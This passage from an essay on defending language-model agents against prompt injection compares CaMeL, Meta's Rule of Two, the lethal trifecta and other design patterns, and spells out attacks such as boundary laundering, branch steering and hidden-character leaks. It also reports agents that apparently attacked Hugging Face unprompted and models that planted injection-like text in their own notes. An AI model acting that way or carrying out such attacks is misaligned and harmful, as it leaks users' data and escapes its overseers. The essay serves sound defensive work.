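A team can avoid the problem by using the assumption to design the system and the measured rate to assess the remaining risks. With m set to 1, the team finds the harms that code has to rule out. In the settlement version, code can limit each late order to one payment, but a customer whose parcel came an hour late could still talk the model into paying the full €200. For that risk, the company wants to know how often persuasion works, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five won't ruin the company.

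In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes a system in which a fixed program that contains no model chooses each operation and any outside action. He proves that the program makes these choices from trusted inputs alone. He can't prove how well the system's answers resist injected text, so he measures it and reports a defense rate of 87 percent against adaptive attackers. A risk register could hold both results, but only the defense rate is a likelihood.

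### Agents that can't pass

A second complaint is that the assumption makes every capable agent look unacceptable. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of Email-Bot, a personal assistant that reads its user's inbox and sends replies. If an attacker can choose its output, one spam email can make it send the contents of the inbox to a stranger, because unlike the company's assistant, it can choose whom it writes to.

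Meta's rule allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Email-Bot has all three. Under the rule, it could read mail only from trusted senders, work without real data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after its user has approved the draft. Each option removes part of its intended function. Meta admits that some highly desired uses, such as background agents for which approvals would be disruptive, will be hard to fit into the rule. nccdavid also concedes that the safest design, a model that only takes in text and returns a response, is too limited to remain the norm.

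A model's privileges can change as it works. Brauchler suggests adjusting them to the input, so that a model could have tools that reboot a server or buy a product while it reads only text from people entitled to do those things, and lose those tools when less trusted text arrives. Meta also allows an agent to move from one pair of properties to another in the same session, for example by cutting off its outside communication before it opens internal systems.

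For some agents, though, the verdict is correct. The report-writing agent that reads 50,000 customer records shouldn't also be able to send email to strangers, even if attacks on it succeed only once in 10,000 attempts. The NCSC and its international partners seem to accept that many agents will fail such a test for now. According to New Business, their joint guidance is to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks.

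Still, the same assumption would rule out letting bookkeepers make payments from the company's account. Companies let them anyway, because most bookkeepers are honest and a thief risks prison. They limit the damage a bookkeeper could do, but they also consider how likely it is. Nobody can deter a model with prison, and an attacker can practice on a copy of it, so companies have a reason to be stricter with models. That reason is much weaker when an agent's input comes only from a few known employees, and a company could then reasonably rely more on measured failure rates.

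### Using the judgment of an untrusted part

The company uses a language model to work out what customers mean, and knowing that the model is untrusted doesn't explain how to use that ability. nccdavid advises validating the model's output strictly. This works for a lookup request, which code can compare with the sender's address, but not for Shostack's expense claim about the grandmother. "Approve" is a valid output even when approval is wrong, and a company that could write code to check whether approval was right wouldn't need the model.

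Requiring that untrusted text never affect the output is too strict. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) notes that banning all influence would rule out ordinary question answering, and proposes a weaker requirement that protects authorization decisions. Shkolnikov similarly lets a less trusted source inform an answer but not override a more trusted one. On this view, the attacker's email may affect what the reply says about a late parcel, but not whose record the tool opens.

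In the email assistant, a sender who manipulates the model usually does little harm to others, because the reply normally goes back to that sender. A customer who tricks the model into inventing a delivery date mostly misleads themselves. The risk is greater when the reply commits the company to something, when the sender is forged, or when the model reads text written by a third party such as the courier.

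When a model's judgment does have to control an action, developers can restrict its output to a form too narrow to carry an instruction. NCC Group describes a model that reads a product description, which an attacker may have written, and suggests how many units to buy. Ordinary code passes on the suggestion only if it is a whole number. The worst an attacker can achieve is a bad suggestion, which the customer can reject before paying. A choice from a fixed list works the same way, so the email assistant could sort complaints into types and leave the response to a program. The company would then give up some of the flexibility it wanted from a language model.

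nccdavid also discusses a factory where a model shuts down production if it detects danger to life. Classing the model as a threat actor doesn't mean removing it. Engineers can add a separate check that halts production under conditions they already know to be deadly, even if the model sees no problem. The opposite mistake is harder to handle, because a program that overrules the model's warnings might overrule a true one. nccdavid would tune the model until the factory can tolerate its false alarms. So code can back up the model's judgment where engineers can specify the danger in advance, and only in that direction.

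The same reasoning gives a partial answer for the expense claim. Code can refuse any hotel that costs more than the policy allows, so the story about the grandmother can no longer get a night at the Ritz approved. Below that limit, nothing checks the model's judgment, and a good storyteller will do better than an honest claimant. A company that already tolerates lenient managers may find that acceptable.

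### Models that leave their scope by themselves

In 2026, some models went beyond their assigned scope with no outside attacker directing them, although David C's word "confusable" suggests that someone confuses the model. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute saw similar behavior in simulation when it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off. Willison also reports that OpenAI found that models in training had planted injection-like text in summaries they wrote for their own later use.

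The privilege-drop rule gives little protection here. A model that reads only the company's instructions and its own notes keeps the company's privileges, and it would also pass Brauchler's refined test. nccdavid's blunter version covers these cases because it treats the model as a possible attacker regardless of what it has read. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* covers them too, since its list of threats includes misaligned models as well as prompt-injected ones.

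For the email assistant, it hardly matters whether a request for another customer's record comes from an attacker's paragraph, a mistake or the model's own bad behavior, because the restricted lookup tool refuses it in every case. The model can only send text to the controlling program, so it has few ways around the checks. An agent that can run its own commands on a computer has many more, including flaws in the software meant to confine it. For such an agent, the practitioner has to list everything it could reach from that computer, not only what an attacker could do with each tool.

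## What systems built around an untrusted model cost and leave exposed

The restricted lookup tool protects customer records because the email assistant has a narrow job. Every email concerns its own sender, so a programmer can decide in advance whose record the tool may open. A personal assistant is harder to restrict. Its owner might ask it today to send a colleague a summary of the job applicants and tomorrow to move a meeting, and each request needs different data and tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is an attempt to work out the right restrictions for each request.

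### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, which splits an agent between two language models so that the one that reads untrusted text has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the steps:

1. The planning model reads the owner's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the emails or documents the program will work on, so nothing in them can affect the program.
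2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes every tool call.
3. Where the program has to make sense of untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as a name or a date, and the interpreter stores it in a variable that the planning model can't read.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and tracks which values the program computed from which others.
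5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a Python function that looks at the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses it.

In one of their examples, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model pick out Bob's email address, and sends a message about a meeting to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to this program, but they can try to get the quarantined model to return their own address instead of Bob's. If that works, the program sends them the message. Only a policy on recipients would prevent this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) similarly notes that splitting an agent between two models protects the choice of actions but not necessarily the data those actions use.

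### The email assistant under CaMeL

Nobody types requests to the email assistant, so the planning model would use the company's standing instructions to write one program that runs on every email. The program could take the sender's address from the mail server, look up the record for that address, have the quarantined model write a reply from the email and the record, and send the reply to the sender. The attacker's paragraph would reach only the quarantined model, which can't request another record.

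The planning model might write a different program that looks just as sensible. Some customers write from addresses the company doesn't have on file, so the program could use the quarantined model to identify the customer from the email, then look up that name. Without injecting any instruction, the attacker could then claim to be the other customer, and the program would run exactly as planned and send out the record.

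To stop this, the company would label each record to show that its subject is the only outsider allowed to read it, and write a policy that blocks mailing anything computed from the record to anyone else. This policy is the STPA analyst's constraint written as code. It blocks the attack whatever program the planning model writes, as long as the labels are correct.

Since one program would serve every email, a programmer could write and review it once, and the company wouldn't need the planning model. CaMeL is worth using mainly for agents whose owners keep asking for new things.

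### Tasks lost and attacks stopped

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured that cost on five language models. They ran CaMeL in every agent of systems where a coordinator delegates work to specialized agents. They set no policies, so their results show only what the fixed program achieves.

On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, the success rate of agents with CaMeL was 21.6 percentage points lower than that of undefended agents, a difference of about 24 tasks. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points, or about 15 tasks. The attack tests used an adapted version of AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with injections planted in the data. Each model was tested on 949 combinations of task and injection.

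| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Judging by this table alone, a company using GPT-5.5 would complete fewer tasks with CaMeL and gain no security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since stronger adaptive attacks have beaten every leading model. The argument for CaMeL doesn't depend on the benchmark, because the planning model writes the program without seeing the attacker's text, whether the attack is one of the 949 in the test or one nobody has tried yet. The benchmark is more useful for checking whether the software enforces the design, and the small numbers for GPT-4.1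 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show that some attacks still succeeded.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. Suppose a customer's record shows that an order went out in two parcels. An ordinary agent would look up the second parcel, but a CaMeL program does so only if the planning model anticipated this. In some of the maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the exact machine or dates requested and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without accounting for the difference. Stronger models seem to write programs that cover more possibilities, which would explain why they lost fewer tasks.

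Developers also have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes code to process output it won't see. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this a modest, one-time job. The design is also slow. Reviewing ten emails with the quarantined model can take more than ten seconds, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). In internal tests, reusing old programs and replacing the model with ordinary code for structured data cut time and token use by up to half.

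### Text that becomes trusted on the way

Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in these tests worked the same way, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. In their example, a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent has its quarantined model summarize the result, then pastes the summary into an instruction telling a notification agent to send it to Julie.

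The notification agent treats the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model reads the planted instruction and writes a program that also emails the applicants' data to the outsider. This happens even though all three agents follow CaMeL's rules.

The researchers also prove a more general result: some user request will let untrusted text change what a system does if the system has at least two agents and one tool that returns such text, and the agents can use tool results when they write instructions for each other. Their remedy gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, with an interpreter that blocks any instruction computed from a tool's output. No attack succeeded against this version, but it scored another 3.2 points lower on the maintenance tasks.

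Hernan and colleagues worried in 2006 that individually safe parts might be unsafe in combination. A data-flow diagram would show the arrow from the coordinating agent to the notification agent, and an analyst who worked out who could have written each part of the message would find the attack. But an analyst who assumes that flows inside the company's boundary are secure, as in the healthcare study, would skip that arrow.

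The interpreter's labels can also be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap in how CaMeL labels a value that depends on an untrusted condition. Suppose a program for the email assistant sets a refund to "no" and changes it to "yes" if the quarantined model finds the complaint genuine. If the model doesn't find it genuine, the refund stays at "no" with a trusted label, even though the customer's email determined that value. The paper also notes that CaMeL retries failed programs, and that the pattern of failures can reveal private information.

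Refusals can leak information too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that an attacker who sees the contents of an agent's refused requests can learn about private notes the agent has read, even if the agent labels the notes correctly. Showing the attacker only which tool the agent tried to use is harmless. So if a policy blocks one of the email assistant's replies, the company can log the blocked text but shouldn't quote it to the customer.

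### Simpler patterns

CaMeL is an elaborate version of an approach that developers can apply in simpler forms. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that share one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
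|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any request the developers didn't foresee, and any comment on the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted data | Choosing the next action based on what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns something like yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents and short answers |
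| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted text only through placeholders that a quarantined model fills in | Planning based on what the text says |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Any step the program doesn't include |
| Context-minimization | The software deletes the user's message after turning it into a query | Answers that take account of how the user put the request |

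How much usefulness an agent loses depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a personal email and calendar assistant to lose little under plan-then-execute, because the owner's request usually determines which actions are needed. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer look at a result and decide that it needs another query.

None of the first five patterns protects against the user's own message. The user of a company's chatbot is the customer, so the paper's closest match to the email assistant is its case study of a furniture retailer. To stop one customer from returning another's order, the paper suggests asking for the customer's credentials or blocking access to anyone else's data during the session. The restricted lookup tool does the latter. Context-minimization helps with a different attack, in which a customer asks for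 a car quote and tries to talk the model into a large discount. The software turns the request into a database query, deletes the message and has the model write the quote from the query's result.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they use current language models. That seems right for agents that choose their next action based on whatever they have just read, since each pattern works by preventing this. CaMeL's results suggest that the most capable models can still do a wide range of tasks under this restriction.

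### Controlling where information goes

CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, an older field of computer security that uses software to track the source of data and stop it from going where its label forbids. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveys other ways of applying the idea to agents. RTBAS monitors what leaves the agent, to prevent leaks of private data. AgentArmor analyzes records of an agent's run for anomalies. DRIFT, ACE and PFI, like CaMeL, ensure that the agent's main logic comes only from trusted instructions. Some systems are looser by design, letting the agent work with untrusted data but blocking particular dangerous destinations.

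Some designs have a language model write the policy from the user's request, which saves work. If the model reads nothing else, an attacker can't influence the policy, but the model could still misunderstand the request.

CaMeLoT, from September 2026, checks a program against its policies before the program runs. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time during the run, so a program can do a lot of work before it reaches a forbidden call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. A program that leaves out the approval fails only at the end. CaMeLoT translates the program into a diagram of every path it could take and uses a tool called a model checker to test the rules on each path. If a rule fails, the planning model gets a description of the offending path and can repair the program.

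The method treats a loop as able to run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs. It also checks one program at a time. If a customer sends the email assistant two emails about the same late order, each email starts its own run, and each run pays once. The settlement tool, which can keep a record of earlier payments, therefore still has to enforce the rule against paying twice.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to control in this way. For these agents, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* limits how the program can call the quarantined model and adds redundancy to that model's work, but adds no policies on data.

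### Defenses that only lower the odds

Marking outside text restricts the agent much less, because the agent keeps all its tools and can still change its plans as it works. Microsoft's spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can more easily tell where it came from. For example, the program controlling an email assistant could put a special character between all the words of an email and instruct the model never to obey text marked this way.

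*AutoDojo* (2026) argues that such markings and injection-detection filters make it harder for an injection to pass as a legitimate instruction but don't change what counts as instruction-like text. This is why adaptive attackers do so well against them. In the formula for expected loss, spotlighting lowers m, the chance that the model gives in to an injection, and CaMeL lowers c, the chance that harm then follows.

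A company can use CaMeL and spotlighting together. CaMeL's quarantined model still reads the attacker's text, and spotlighting might make it less likely to return the wrong address. But the company should use spotlighting to reduce errors and rely on the policy to keep the record from leaving.

### Two rules of thumb

Many teams will never build an interpreter, so two short rules have become popular. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it out. Willison addresses users as well as developers, because users can create this combination themselves by connecting tools from different sources. One GitHub tool had all three, since it could read issues that anyone can file, open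 private code and publish changes that an attacker could see.

Meta's Rule of Two is partly based on Willison's rule. It allows an agent only two of three similar properties unless someone supervises it. It covers more than Willison's, because its second property includes access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and its third includes changing things as well as communicating. Meta applies it to three more agents. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's details, so it has to ask before it books anything. A research assistant can visit any website and fill in forms, so it runs in a browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent with access to live systems may read only material from trusted authors.

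Both rules describe a path from a source an attacker can write to, through something valuable, to a way out. Analysts can trace this path on a data-flow diagram, although in STRIDE they examine one element at a time. But the rules apply regardless of whose data travels along the path. The restricted email assistant reads strangers' emails, opens a private record and sends email to the outside, so it breaks both rules if they are read literally, even though it sends each record only to the person it describes.

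The opposite complaint is that the rules are too lenient. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, an OWASP contributor, called them helpful for limiting damage but not complete defenses. He said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present. The magazine doesn't name the research, so it is hard to tell which two properties he meant or how serious the attacks were.

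Other sources support a version of the claim. *Lethal Bifecta*, unsigned notes on a talk by Andrew Bullen of the payments company Stripe, describes the danger of combining untrusted content with a sensitive action. Blocking an agent's outside communication doesn't stop it from damaging the company's own database. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a web page told the agent to send a suspicious link to a colleague, Alice, and the agent did so. The attack needed untrusted text and a way to send messages, but no private data. The same is true of the attack in which someone forges a customer's address to make the email assistant send that customer a request for bank details.

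These cases don't count against Willison's rule, which is about data theft. Whether they count against Meta's depends on what a "sensitive system" is. If a company's chat service is one, as Meta could argue, the agent that messaged Alice had all three properties. But if every system where an agent could do harm is sensitive, the rule helps only teams that already know where harm could happen. Bullen said much the same about his own version, calling the word "sensitive" "very load-bearing". He generally uses it to cover changes to live systems, broad communications and sending messages. Fogel's warning is therefore fair for teams that take Meta's second property to mean only private data.

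Teams also differ in which property they can remove. *Lethal Trifecta*, from the same set of notes, reports Stripe's view that outside communication is the only one a real company can feasibly remove, because most agents need private data and filtering out untrusted content makes them less useful. The email assistant exists to send replies, so its company restricted the data instead.

### What an attacker can still do

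Even if the company correctly implements the restricted lookup tool, the labels on every value, and the policy on every tool, several problems remain. Component-based analysis can represent some of them better than others.

| What remains | Example in the email assistant | Whether component-based analysis can represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or slanted text | A complaint makes the weekly summary for managers blame the wrong courier | Partly, because the diagram shows who reads the summary but nobody can specify a correct one |
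| Misuse of permitted actions | A customer talks the model into the full €200 for a parcel that came an hour late | Yes, if the analyst assumes an attacker chooses the arguments of every permitted call |
| Careless approval | An employee approves replies without reading them | Poorly, because the diagram shows the approval step but not how carefully anyone reads |
| Wrong policies | A label lists an outdated address as the customer's | Yes for errors in the code, but not for a rule nobody thought to write |
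| Text trusted by mistake | An employee pastes a customer's letter into the assistant's instructions | Yes, if the analyst records who wrote each text as well as who sent it |

The first problem remains even in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, where an injection can still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answers as a lower-consequence outcome, but the consequences depend on who reads the answer and what they do with it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a booking assistant that reads hotel descriptions, one of which might say "always book this hotel". The user could lose money by following the assistant's recommendation, even if the assistant never makes a booking.

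An attacker can combine permitted actions to do more damage than the actions seem to allow. In another case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a file assistant commits in advance to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Fogel reports that lists of approved commands even made some attacks easier, because the lists already included the commands the attacker needed.

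CaMeL has a related gap that Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. If a program pays when the quarantined model judges a complaint genuine and declines otherwise, an attacker can't add a step but can try to influence which branch runs. An analyst can assume the attacker may choose either branch and assess how much harm the worse one would do.

Component-based analysis can show whether the person approving a request sees everything the tool will send. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could hide data in a draft email using characters that don't appear on the screen, so even a careful reader would approve it. A developer can fix this by removing such characters before showing the draft. Component-based analysis is not suited to finding out how often tired people approve something dangerous. That has to be measured, like a model's attack success rate, and Anthropic's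 test of its own users gave a poor result. Approval by voice would probably be worse, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect people to find it much harder to review an email through an audio interface.

Policies suit the old method best, because they are ordinary code that a team can specify, review and test. The analyst can put them on the diagram as a data store and ask who can change them. Labels need the same attention, because a correct policy applied to a wrong label still gives the wrong answer. If the company's records list an address that a customer once shared with a former partner, the interpreter will label the partner as a permitted reader, and the assistant will send the partner the customer's record on request. To find this, an analyst would have to trace the address back to the form where the customer entered it, years before the company had an assistant.
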